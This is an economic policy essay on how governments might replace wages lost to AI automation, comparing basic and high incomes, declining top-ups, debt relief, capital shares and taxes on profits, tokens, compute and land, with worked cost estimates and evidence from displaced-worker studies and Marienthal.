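Anthropic's framework deals with this problem by changing the policies as unemployment rises. The unemployment rate was 4.3 percent when the company published the framework in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Wider access to investment accounts, wage insurance, retention credits, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations |
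| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, payments for basic needs, rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, more public investment in care and similar work, possibly a basic income or public wealth funds |

The payments for basic needs would go to people whose unemployment benefits had run out and to new job seekers who had searched for some time without success. People who took jobs in fields with too few workers, such as elder care, would receive more.

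Anthropic does not say which peak in unemployment its third level refers to. US unemployment was around 10 percent in 1983 and 2009 and reached 25 percent in 1933, according to Gizmodo, so it is unclear what should happen at 15 percent, when about 26 million Americans would be out of work. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and the labour share but sets no thresholds for them, so a long fall in wages with unemployment at 4 percent would not trigger anything.

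Anthropic sells the technology that might cause the job losses, and says it is willing to help pay for the response. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. The company lists possible taxes for the third level, including levies on AI use, but does not yet endorse any or suggest a rate.

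In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to begin with incentives that keep people employed. He would accept some inefficiency because he thinks growth from AI should make up for it. He considers meaning and purpose more important than money in the end, but thinks policy can do little to provide them except buy time.

Amodei would move on to long-term income support, such as a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains, only if job loss proved large and the demand for labour fell permanently. A deep recession followed by a recovery would not meet this condition. But nobody can tell at the start whether a fall in demand is permanent, and a government that waited for proof could leave people without support for years after their benefits ended.

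### When this becomes a universal payment

At the third level, Anthropic would let benefits based on past wages "converge toward a common floor" over time. If benefits replace half of a person's old pay, the bookkeeper receives $34,000 a year and a cashier who earned $30,000 receives $15,000. The difference makes sense for six months, because each has rent and other bills that fit their old income. After five years without work, it is hard to justify paying the bookkeeper more than twice as much. A common floor would be fairer to the cashier, although well-paid workers would lose much more of their former income.

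The common floor would be close to a guaranteed minimum income as long as only people with little or no work received it. It would become a basic income once the government stopped checking earnings and paid people with jobs as well. Checking earnings would save a great deal of money if one adult in ten qualified. It would save much less if eight in ten did, and would still discourage people from taking the few jobs that remained.

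## Whether an automated economy could pay for a basic or a high income

If most adults lived on a universal payment, few would have earnings from which to pay it back in taxes, so its net cost would be close to its gross cost. The gross cost is therefore the better estimate of how much money an automated economy would have to raise.

### The cost as a share of GDP

US GDP was running at about $33 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, pre-tax company profits of $4.83 trillion made up 14.9 percent of GDP, according to the fund manager GSFM's *Corporate Profits Before Taxes As A Share Of Nominal GDP* (2026), which implies a total of $32.4 trillion. The official release, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, then shows growth at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before inflation is taken out.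 U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025) gives 73.1 million children in a population of about 340 million, which leaves roughly 270 million adults. The benchmark payments would cost

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion, or 9.8 percent of GDP

270 million × $60,000 = $16.2 trillion, or 49 percent of GDP

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects federal revenue to average 17.7 percent of GDP over the next decade and spending to average 23.8 percent, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). A basic income would use more than half of that revenue, and a high income would cost nearly three times all of it. The federal government already borrows heavily. In the first 11 months of fiscal year 2026, it collected $4.8 trillion and spent $6.8 trillion, according to CBO figures in The Fiscal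 Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

Growth would make a high income easier to afford. For the payments to take only a quarter of GDP, the economy would have to reach $64.8 trillion, a little under twice its present size. At a growth rate of g, the number of years, n, comes from

33 × (1 + g)^n = 64.8

| Share of GDP the high income takes | GDP needed | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
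|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | $33 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | $65 trillion | 34 | 7 |
| 10% | $162 trillion | 80 | 17 |

The growth rates are after inflation, and the table holds both the payment and the number of adults fixed. If the adult population grew by half a percent a year, the 34-year wait would become about 46 years. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second. At 4.3 percent, the wait would be about 16 years. It would be seven years only if AI raised growth to a rate that no rich country has kept up for long.

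A payment of $60,000 a year to each adult is about half of output per adult today and would be about a quarter if the economy doubled. Even a quarter of GDP is slightly more than CBO expects the federal government to spend in total, so federal spending would be nearly half of GDP unless the payment replaced large programmes such as Social Security. As with a fixed basic income, people with no other income would fall behind as the economy grew.

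### Why revenue falls as need rises

A country can produce enough to support everyone while its government lacks the revenue to do it, because governments tax work much more heavily than they tax machines. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied $1,779 billion of the $2,098 billion in federal receipts between October 2025 and February 2026, or 85 percent, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for February 2026* (2026). Investors paid some of the income tax, but $1,535 billion of the total was withheld, mostly from pay. The corporate income tax raised $111 billion, 23 percent less than a year earlier, although profits were rising.

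As a rule of thumb, taxes take about a third of the cost of employing someone in the rich countries of the OECD, according to Leonard Wossnig (2026) in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. An employer that spends $90,000 a year on a worker therefore generates about $30,000 in tax. If software took over the job at almost no cost, the whole $90,000 could become profit. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, puts the effective federal tax rate on US company profits at 14.5 percent, which would yield about $13,000. The government would then lose about $17,000 a year just as the worker starts to need support. Taxes on dividends would recover some of it, but only when the company pays the money out to owners who owe tax.

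The Swiss basic income proposal, which went to a vote in 2016, depended on wages even more directly. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and a quarter of that for each child. The government estimated that this would cost about 208 billion francs a year. Most of the money, about 128 billion, would come from earned income. Someone earning 6,000 francs a month would give up 2,500 of it and receive 2,500 as basic income, so neither their total income nor the budget would change. Another 55 billion would come from social benefits that the payment replaced, leaving about 25 billion for new taxes to cover.

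If automation then removed half of the earnings that the plan relied on, the plan would lose about 64 billion francs of its funding. The total cost would still be 208 billion, but the amount needed from new taxes would rise from 25 billion to 89 billion, or to 153 billion if nobody earned a wage. The plan was reasonable for Switzerland in 2016, when most adults worked, but it would have run short of money if automation had caused the widespread job loss that people now cite as the reason for a basic income.

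### Why Growiec and colleagues would tax or share capital

Growiec and colleagues survey the policies that could replace wages as a source of both income and revenue. In their framework, machines need instructions to do anything useful, and either people or AI can supply them. The income of a country's residents is then

Inc = (1 − τK)(1 − ζK)rK + (1 − τH)wH + (1 − τA)(1 − ζA)pA + T

K is physical capital, including chips and robots, and r is what it earns. H is human cognitive work, and w is its wage. A is AI services, and p is their price. Each τ is a tax rate, and each ζ is a foreign-owned share, whose income leaves the country. T is the flat payment.

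Because T is the same for everyone, it does not change the gap between any two people's incomes. If a worker earns $20,000 in wages and an investor receives $220,000, including $200,000 from capital, a payment of $12,000 each raises their incomes to $32,000 and $232,000, still $200,000 apart. If a 12 percent tax on the investor's capital income funds both payments, the investor ends up with $208,000 and the gap narrows to $176,000. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income alone is "neutral for inequality" and that its effect depends entirely on how the government funds it. That is right for absolute gaps but too strong for relative ones, because even before any tax, the payment raises the worker's income from an eleventh of the investor's to about a seventh.

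Which tax would keep raising revenue depends on which input stays scarce. If some essential tasks still need people, human work limits output and wages keep a stable share of income. If AI can do every task, Growiec and colleagues expect the share going to physical capital to approach 100 percent. Software can be copied almost instantly onto any available hardware, but chips, data centres and robots take time and materials to build, so their owners collect the income. In both cases, the share earned by AI software may rise sharply for a time but eventually falls towards zero.

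Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either universal basic capital or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. Either equal ownership of all capital or a 100 percent tax on capital income would give everyone the same income. In practice they expect ownership to work better, because under a tax the people who still hold the capital have reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for a smaller payment. They deliberately leave saving behaviour and competition out of their framework, so it cannot show how high a capital tax could go before investment fell.

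Wossnig simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods while machines take over most tasks. With no taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. A 30 percent income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, but a 2 percent yearly wealth tax, paid partly in shares, lowers it to about 0.15. Wossnig treats that reduction as an upper limit because the simulated state takes over shares without affecting their price. The coefficient also measures wealth rather than living standards, and a basic income can make a household live much better without increasing what it owns.

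In the same simulation, the returns on public shares did not make up for taxes that were too low, which is a reason for supporters of public ownership to be cautious. A state that owned capital and promised a universal income fell into debt that grew faster than the economy when it taxed income at 15 percent. With a 30 percent tax, the state stayed solvent and built up a fund from its surpluses.

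### What each tax reaches

| Tax on | What it reaches | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Profits, dividends, interest and gains in every industry | Moving capital abroad, understating its value |
| Company profits | Profit that companies report in the country | Paying deductible fees to a foreign affiliate |
| Tokens | The amount of text AI models process | Changing how a token is counted, buying from foreign providers |
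| Compute and robots | Physical machines | Building them in another country |
| Land | Rents and site values | Disputing the valuation |
| Consumption | Spending, whatever income it comes from | Saving the money, spending it abroad |

Profits are an obvious source of funding because they are at record levels. The economist Dean Baker (2026) reports in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that after-tax profits made up 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter, or about $4 trillion a year. If the government took all of it, it could pay for the benchmark basic income but only a quarter of the high one, and companies would have no reason to invest. Profits would have to be several times larger to fund a high income.

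Token taxes have attracted the most political interest in 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan for displaced workers. Dave Friedman objected that providers decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. He also pointed out that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, if a million tokens cost $10 and the tax on them is $1, a year later the same tokens would cost 5 cents and the $1 tax would be 20 times the price.

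A percentage charge avoids that problem. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed charging 10 percent of what customers pay for tokens and holding the money in a fund for displaced workers. Revenue would still shrink unless use grew as fast as prices fell. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality for a while, but they rank it last over the long run because they expect software's share of income to fall toward zero.

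Their argument favours taxing hardware. Inspectors can count robots and data centres, but companies can build new ones elsewhere. They discuss a proposal from Larsen and colleagues in which countries would agree to cap computing power and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". A company would have to buy a permit before building, which makes evasion harder than with a tax on later profits. The scheme depends on an agreement between governments that are now competing to attract data centres. A tax on electricity would be simpler to run because meters already record how much a data centre uses, but it would raise less as chips became more efficient.

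Owners cannot move land abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite, so taxing away all of those earnings would pay for only about half of the benchmark basic income. That share might rise if the supply of land and energy came to limit an automated economy's output. To tax land alone, assessors would have to separate the value of a site from the value of the data centre on it.

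The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work the survey also covers, think a consumption tax suits the transition best. It does not penalise investment, and it taxes investors' spending as well as workers'. It weighs most on poor households, but as with Yang's value-added tax, the payment would more than make up for that. The tax would work less well late in the process if the owners of AI spent most of their income on more robots and chips instead of consumption. The government would then have to tax the capital directly.

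### Could AI profits alone fund a basic income?

Nayebi calculates how productive AI would have to become for the public share of its profits to cover a basic income. That income is the same $12,000 for each adult, which is 11 percent of the smaller GDP of 2024. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42 percent of tasks and that 60 percent of AI income goes on running costs such as computing and energy. If the government collects 14.5 percent of the rest, as it now does from company profits, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive on those tasks as automation is today. If taxes and public ownership together captured 33 percent, the threshold would be 3.2 times. Using other countries' tax rates as rough guides, the threshold ranges from 3.5 times in Japan to 7.7 times in the United Arab Emirates.

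The 5.6 figure fails a simple check. After running costs, 40 cents of each dollar of AI income are left, and the government gets 14.5 percent of that, or 5.8 cents. To raise 11 percent of GDP, AI income would have to equal

0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.40) = 1.9 times GDP

No single source of income can exceed the income of the whole economy, and Nayebi's production equation also rules this out. With a public share of 33 percent, the same division gives 0.83, so AI would have to earn 83 percent of GDP, which is possible only if people earn very little. With a public share below 27.5 percent, AI's earnings could not fund the payment at any level of AI capability.

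The correction strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that better AI will not fund a broad payment unless governments also take a larger share of what it earns. On these assumptions, the present US tax on profits could never raise enough from AI income alone to pay for a basic income. A high income costing 49 percent of GDP, as it would today, would be unaffordable even if the state owned every AI company, because only 40 percent of AI income remains after costs. If GDP nearly doubled, so that the payment took a quarter of it, the public would still need at least 62.5 percent of the AI income left after costs.

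These results are sensitive to the running costs, which Nayebi bases on estimates of OpenAI's margins. If costs took 20 percent of AI income instead of 60, the public share needed in that last case would be 31 percent. One company's running costs are also income for chipmakers and power companies, and the government can tax that income too. Nayebi's 60 percent assumption is therefore pessimistic for an economy that makes its own chips and electricity.

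Nayebi finds that a payment is easier to fund when a few companies dominate the market, because they earn larger profits that the government can tax. If new competitors drive prices down, customers gain but the government has less to tax. However, Nayebi does not recommend monopoly, which would leave governments and customers dependent on a handful of suppliers.

### Countries that import their AI

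The United States can at least tax the people who own its AI companies. Most countries have no leading AI company, and income that belongs to foreign owners may leave the country before the government can redistribute it. Growiec and colleagues point out that this can make the domestic income distribution look more equal, because the people who gain most live elsewhere, even though the country as a whole is poorer.

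Wossnig studies this case for Britain and expects the lasting profit to come from AI models, whereas Growiec and colleagues expect it to come from hardware. Many suppliers can rent out similar chips, so competition should push down what chips earn, but the owner of a leading model and a trusted brand can keep charging well above cost. A tax on machines would miss most of the gains if Wossnig is right, while a tax on AI software would miss them if hardware stays scarce. Company accounts cannot yet settle the question, since the leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026. Wossnig assumes that the profit equals a quarter of the value added by the cognitive side of the economy.

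In the simulation, the foreign company charges its British operation a licence fee for the model. The fee counts as a business cost, so hardly any profit in Britain is subject to corporate tax. The fee equals about 13 percent of British output every year, and the owner uses the money to buy British assets.

| British policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|
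| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, returned to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together, with servers in Britain | 5.2% | 48% |

The best of these raises 5.2 percent of output, about half the cost of a basic income set at a tenth of GDP. The rates are also higher than Britain could easily impose. Its current digital services tax, which has a different base, takes 2 percent of revenue, and tax treaties usually cap taxes on licence fees far below 30 percent. Digital services taxes have already angered the United States, where most of the companies that pay them are based.

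Despite a common objection to such levies, moving servers abroad makes no difference in the simulation, because the levy falls on what British customers buy, wherever the computing happens. Booking the fee through an affiliate in a low-tax country does reduce tax revenue, from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output in a version with heavier taxes. Nayebi likewise argues that importing countries need reporting rules, taxes on outgoing payments and joint audits more than they need a higher headline rate.

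If the foreign company responds to a tax on the fee by offering Britain less capable AI, output settles about a fifth lower, though revenue keeps rising with the tax rate at every rate Wossnig tried, up to 40 percent. The ownership figures are less reliable because they assume the company spends all its British earnings on British assets. If it took the earnings home as goods instead, it would own none of Britain's capital, but Britain would invest less and its output would be roughly 25 to 30 percent lower.

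A country in this position could also support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers already give away strong ones. If they became good enough for most work, foreign companies could no longer charge much above cost, and British firms and customers would keep the difference. The licence fees would shrink, leaving less money for a universal payment, so the government would have to make up the shortfall from the firms and customers who had gained.

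Poorer countries would find all of this harder, since they have fewer tax inspectors and less power to resist trade retaliation. Growiec and colleagues cite a suggestion that if machines could do all work, a basic income would need to be run globally. No international body can tax AI companies to fund it, and the governments of the countries where those companies are based would have to agree to share revenue they could otherwise spend on their own citizens.

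## How much of a high earner's lost wage a flat payment replaces

A flat payment gives everyone the same sum, but people who lose their jobs lose very different wages. The replacement rate is the share of former earnings that a payment replaces. Suppose AI takes over the jobs of a shop worker who earns $35,000 a year and a software engineer who earns $180,000, and neither finds another job.

| Payment per year | Shop worker | Software engineer |
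|---|---|---|
| Basic income, $12,000 | 34% | 7% |
| High income, $60,000 | 171% | 33% |

The basic income leaves both the shop worker and the engineer much poorer. The high income makes the shop worker $25,000 a year better off than when he had a job, and the engineer $120,000 a year worse off.

These rates use wages before tax. If the payments were tax-free, and he had paid 15 percent of his wage in tax and she had paid 30 percent of hers, the high income would replace about 202 percent of his take-home pay and 48 percent of hers. The share replaced also depends on the household, because each adult receives a payment. An engineer whose husband has never earned anything would share $120,000 with him, two thirds of her old salary, while a single mother on the same salary would have only her own $60,000.

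Today's economy could not support a flat payment large enough for the engineer to lose nothing. The cost would be

270 million adults × $180,000 = $48.6 trillion

which is 147 percent of GDP. Dividing the whole of GDP equally would give each adult about $122,000 and leave nothing for investment, schools or hospitals. For a payment of $180,000 to take only a quarter of GDP, the economy would have to grow to nearly six times its present size. That would take about 90 years at 2 percent growth and 19 years at 10 percent, even if the number of adults stayed the same. Until then, a government that wants to protect the engineer's income has to pay her more than it pays other people.

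### Commitments made on the old wage

Someone who has always lived on $60,000 a year has a home and habits that fit that income, but the engineer took on her commitments while earning three times as much. Suppose she took home $10,500 a month and owed $6,400 of it in fixed payments: $3,600 for the mortgage, $1,800 for school fees and $1,000 for student and car loans. A high income of $5,000 a month would leave her $1,400 short before the family bought any food. A basic income would cover little more than a quarter of the mortgage payment.

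She can move her children to a public school and sell the house, but both take time. If many engineers in the same city lose their jobs at once, more of them will be selling homes to fewer buyers, and her house may sell for less than she owes. She will probably also stop paying into her pension and lose years of investment growth. Anthropic expects that at 10 percent unemployment families would revise or abandon their plans for homes, education and retirement. The falling prices that Musk predicts would make her groceries cheaper but would not reduce her $3,600 mortgage payment.

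The shop worker has smaller commitments than the engineer but less to fall back on. If his rent is $1,100 a month, a basic income does not cover it, and he has no house to sell. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, low- and middle-income workers cannot meet their basic needs even on regular unemployment benefits without drawing on savings, which most American households lack. The engineer loses a larger share of her income under either flat payment, but the shop worker may go hungry sooner under a basic income.

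### What displaced workers have lost in the past

Most people who lose a job eventually find another, so the typical loss has been far smaller than a whole wage. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, measured this loss with American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They compared the earnings of men who left their employer during a mass layoff with those of similar men who kept their jobs. The men who left were 50 or younger and had worked for that employer for at least three years. A mass layoff meant that a firm with at least 50 employees shrank by 30 percent or more.

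In the first year, the displaced men earned 25 percent less than their former pay if they lost their jobs while the economy was growing, and 39 percent less if they lost them in a recession. After 10 to 20 years, the gap was still about 10 percent for the first group and 15 to 20 percent for the second.

Davis and von Wachter then added up the losses over 20 years, discounting future losses by 5 percent a year. The total came to 1.4 years of former pay when national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. They also describe a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, which found larger losses in Pennsylvania in the depressed early 1980s. Laid-off workers' earnings there fell by more than 50 percent at first and were still down 30 percent five years later.

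The next table applies the two averages to the shop worker and the engineer. A basic income paid over the same 20 years and discounted the same way is worth about $157,000.

| | Shop worker | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when unemployment is low | $49,000 | $252,000 |
| Loss when unemployment is high | $98,000 | $504,000 |
| Share of loss that a basic income covers | all of it | 31% to 62% |

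A basic income would therefore protect the shop worker well as long as he could find other work. The engineer would gain less than the table suggests, because once back in a well-paid job she would probably pay more in tax to fund the basic income than she received from it. These estimates are rough because the averages come from long-serving men at larger firms. Davis and von Wachter also point out that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship.

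*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that 70 percent of displaced workers moved to firms that paid at least as generously as their old ones, but their hourly wages still fell and recovered slowly. More than half of the wage loss came from the end of a good match between a particular worker and a particular employer. An engineer who has spent ten years on one company's software, for example, is worth more to that company than to any other.

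Recent figures suggest that displaced workers who find new jobs are now less likely to match their old pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About two thirds were working again in January 2026, with similar rates for sales and office workers (69 percent) and for managers and professionals (65 percent). Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. The survey covers job losses from many causes, so this decline does not measure AI's effect.

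People who lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to Goldman Sachs research reported by Lichtenberg. In earlier waves of automation, young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as others who lost jobs to technology. That would favour the engineer if AI leaves enough other professional jobs for her to move into.

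Goldman also expects most AI layoffs to come in a recession, because companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the larger losses in the table will be the better estimates.

### Whose jobs AI has affected so far

So far, the harm to workers from AI has appeared mainly among people at the start of their careers, so an experienced engineer earning $180,000 is not yet a typical case. College graduates are more likely than other workers to be in occupations exposed to AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, but exposure means only that AI can do many of the tasks in a job.

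The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, who used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace:

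0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed, and salaries changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

The Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is the main cause of young people's difficulties, since unemployment has risen among young workers both with and without degrees. A general slowdown could explain that rise, but not why employment within the same age group fell in occupations exposed to AI and grew in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that this gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. They present the figures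 as an early warning rather than proof that AI caused the decline.

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, according to research described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, but they also blame higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

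The clearest case of someone hurt by AI may therefore be a graduate who expected to become a software engineer and never got a first job. She has lost a career's worth of future pay but has no former wage to replace. She also has no mortgage, though she may have student loans. A flat payment would at least give her as much as it gives anyone else.

### What each remedy would pay

Besides a flat payment, a government could offer the two workers benefits proportional to their past pay, a top-up that declines over several years, debt relief, or a share of capital.

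Unemployment insurance is a familiar proportional benefit. Equitable Growth reports proposals for a national replacement rate of 50 or 75 percent, while benefits in Florida, Arizona and some other states are less than 15 percent of the average weekly wage. At a 50 percent rate with no upper limit on payments, 26 weeks of benefits, the maximum in most states, would total $8,750 for the shop worker and $45,000 for the engineer.

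A declining top-up would give people time to adjust. If F is the flat payment, w the old wage and s the share of the gap that the government covers, the total payment, P, is

P = F + s(w − F)

Suppose F is the basic income and s is 60 percent in the first year, 45 in the second, 30 in the third, 15 in the fourth and zero after that. The engineer would receive $112,800 in the first year, $87,600 in the second, $62,400 in the third, $37,200 in the fourth, and then the $12,000 a year that everyone gets.

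| Remedy | Shop worker, year 1 | Engineer, year 1 | Shop worker, year 5 | Engineer, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| High income | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Half of past pay for 26 weeks | $8,750 | $45,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Basic income with declining top-up | $25,800 | $112,800 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Two-year pause on loan payments | $3,000 | $55,200 | $0 | $0 |
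| Equal share in Sanders's proposed fund | $1,020 | $1,020 | $1,020 | $1,020 |

In the first year, the top-up replaces 74 percent of the shop worker's wage and 63 percent of the engineer's. Half of past pay for 26 weeks replaces only 25 percent of either worker's yearly wage. The top-up would be affordable if job losses stayed near Goldman's forecast. It adds $84,000 over four years for someone on the average private-sector wage of $68,000. If 1.5 million people lost their jobs each year, the top-ups would cost about $126 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP, in addition to the basic income, even if none of them found work. But if 80 million people lost their jobs within a few years, the top-ups would total $6.7 trillion.

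Private insurance for high earners would have the same problem. Suppose 100 engineers, each earning $180,000, agree to pay any colleague who loses their job half their salary for a year. If one loses their job, the other 99 pay about $910 each. If 30 do, the remaining 70 owe about $38,600 each, and many of them will leave the scheme. Insurance can cover large incomes when losses are rare and scattered, but AI might cause job losses across a whole occupation at once.

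Debt relief addresses fixed commitments most directly. The table is based on a shop worker who pays $250 a month on a car loan and an engineer who pauses her mortgage as well as her other loans. On a $600,000 mortgage at 6 percent, two years of unpaid interest would add about $76,000 to the debt unless the bank or the government absorbed it. Debt relief also does nothing for the shop worker's rent, and it gives more to an engineer who borrowed heavily than to one who saved and paid off her house.

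If both workers own the same amount of capital, they receive the same income from it, which replaces a far larger share of the lower wage. At a yearly payout of 5 percent, the shop worker would need $350,000 of assets to replace half of their old pay, and the engineer would need $1.8 million. Anthropic wants to extend the government's investment accounts for children to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and to let them withdraw money for retraining or moving house. It wants the accounts to start early, but concedes that they would grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

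A new job would be worth more to the engineer than any of these payments. If her earnings fell by the average first-year loss for people displaced in good economic times, she would still earn $135,000. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues for putting full employment ahead of cash payments, because "tighter job markets give workers options". Irwin and Brown report that he would use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Few of those jobs pay $135,000, so his plan would probably help the shop worker more than the engineer.

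### Does society owe the engineer her old income?

Over four years, the declining top-up would give the shop worker $34,500 and the engineer $252,000. With $252,000, the government could pay 21 people a basic income for a year. The case for giving the engineer that much depends on whether society owes people something like their former place on the income scale, or only a good standard of living.

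The best argument for protecting a high earner's income is that other people gain from her loss. She spent years and borrowed money to learn a skill because employers paid well for it. When a company replaces her with software, the company's owners and customers benefit. If they gain more than she loses, they can compensate her in full and still be better off. When a government takes a house to build a road, it pays the owner what that house was worth, not the price of an average one. Unemployment insurance similarly bases its benefits on past wages.

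A high earner who loses her job to AI never owned her customers the way she owned her house, and nobody compensates a café when a better one opens across the street. Her salary was also partly luck, as Van Parijs says of good jobs in general, and it gave her a chance to save that a shop worker never had. An extra dollar usually matters more to someone who can't pay the rent than to someone who has to sell a large house.

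This answer becomes stronger over time. If benefits replaced half of past pay for life, an engineer who started work in 2016 and was earning $180,000 when she lost her job to AI would receive $90,000 a year. An equally able engineer who graduated in 2025 and never found work would receive nothing, because he was born later. In an ordinary labour market, he could catch up with her and the shop worker could retrain as an engineer. If there were no jobs, neither could, and people's pay in the 2020s would determine their incomes for the rest of their lives.

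That example makes it very hard to defend protecting people's rank permanently, but the engineer has a more modest claim to time to change plans that were reasonable when she made them. Within four or five years, her children finish school, she sells the house, and her spending can fit a smaller income. A declining top-up gives her that time, and a cap would make it cheaper. If the government insured only the first $100,000 of a wage, she would receive $64,800 in the first year, or $5,400 a month. That would cover most of the $6,400 a month she had already committed to paying, and the cap would reduce her total top-up over four years from $252,000 to $132,000.

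Some people think society owes an engineer who loses her job a good standard of living, but not her old rank. Even on that view, a basic income of $12,000 a year would be too little, because it is below the poverty line. A high income of $60,000 would probably be enough.

She could also fairly ask why the rule should apply only to wages. If her neighbour's $180,000 a year comes from shares in AI companies, automation may double it while her own income falls to the flat payment. The neighbour did no more than she did to earn a place near the top. If a government refuses to protect high wages because doing so would be unfair, it would have to tax high incomes from capital for the same reason.

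## Whether money can make up for lost status and purpose

A high income would let the software engineer live comfortably, but a flat payment would not replace the other things her job gave her. She ranked above most other earners, and her colleagues recognised her skill. She had a reason to get up at seven, people to eat lunch with, and someone who needed to know why if she was absent. How long she would miss these things may depend on whether her neighbours still had jobs.

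### Marienthal, a village without work

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed in 1929. Two years later, the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues began studying it with a team of ten researchers. The team gave out clothes and ran a sewing class because distressed people might not have confided in reporters (Lazarsfeld, *An unemployed village*, 1932). The material they gathered included records on 478 families, 62 life histories and time sheets from 80 people (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

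*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, calls the unlimited free time that came with unemployment "a tragic gift". Residents borrowed half as many library books as before, and many stopped reading newspapers even when they got them free. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. From a hidden window, the researchers counted how often people stopped as they walked down the main street. About two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with one in six of the women, who still had households to run. On his time sheet, a 33-year-old man accounted for an hour of his morning with the words "in the meantime midday comes around". About half the men gave their occupation on the sheets as "unemployed".

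People who had been well off before the closure either held out for an unusually long time or broke down quickly. One man, who had worked his way up from the factory floor to an office job, sent 130 applications, received no answer and gave up. But some of the poorest residents felt better than before. A widow with three children had always thought other women had better lives than she did. Now she received relief money and no longer had to work in the factory as well as at home, and her neighbours lived much as she did. The engineer would enter a jobless economy with expectations more like the man's, while many low-paid workers might feel somewhat better, as the widow did.

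Marienthal cannot show how much of the harm came from losing work, because its residents were also desperately poor. On average they lived on one schilling a day, and half of their suppers were only coffee and a little bread. Residents with lower morale also tended to have less money. Those the researchers classed as "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month, the "resigned" 30 and the "broken" 23. A village with no jobs but a comfortable income for everyone might have fared very differently.

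### Paid work compared with cash alone

Winkelmann and Winkelmann, in *Unemployment*, estimate that lower income accounts for only 7 to 15 percent of the fall in life satisfaction after a job loss, using surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly. Taken literally, their estimate means that a payment equal to the whole lost wage would leave at least 85 percent of the harm. The exact split is uncertain because it depends on how much income itself raises life satisfaction, which is hard to measure.

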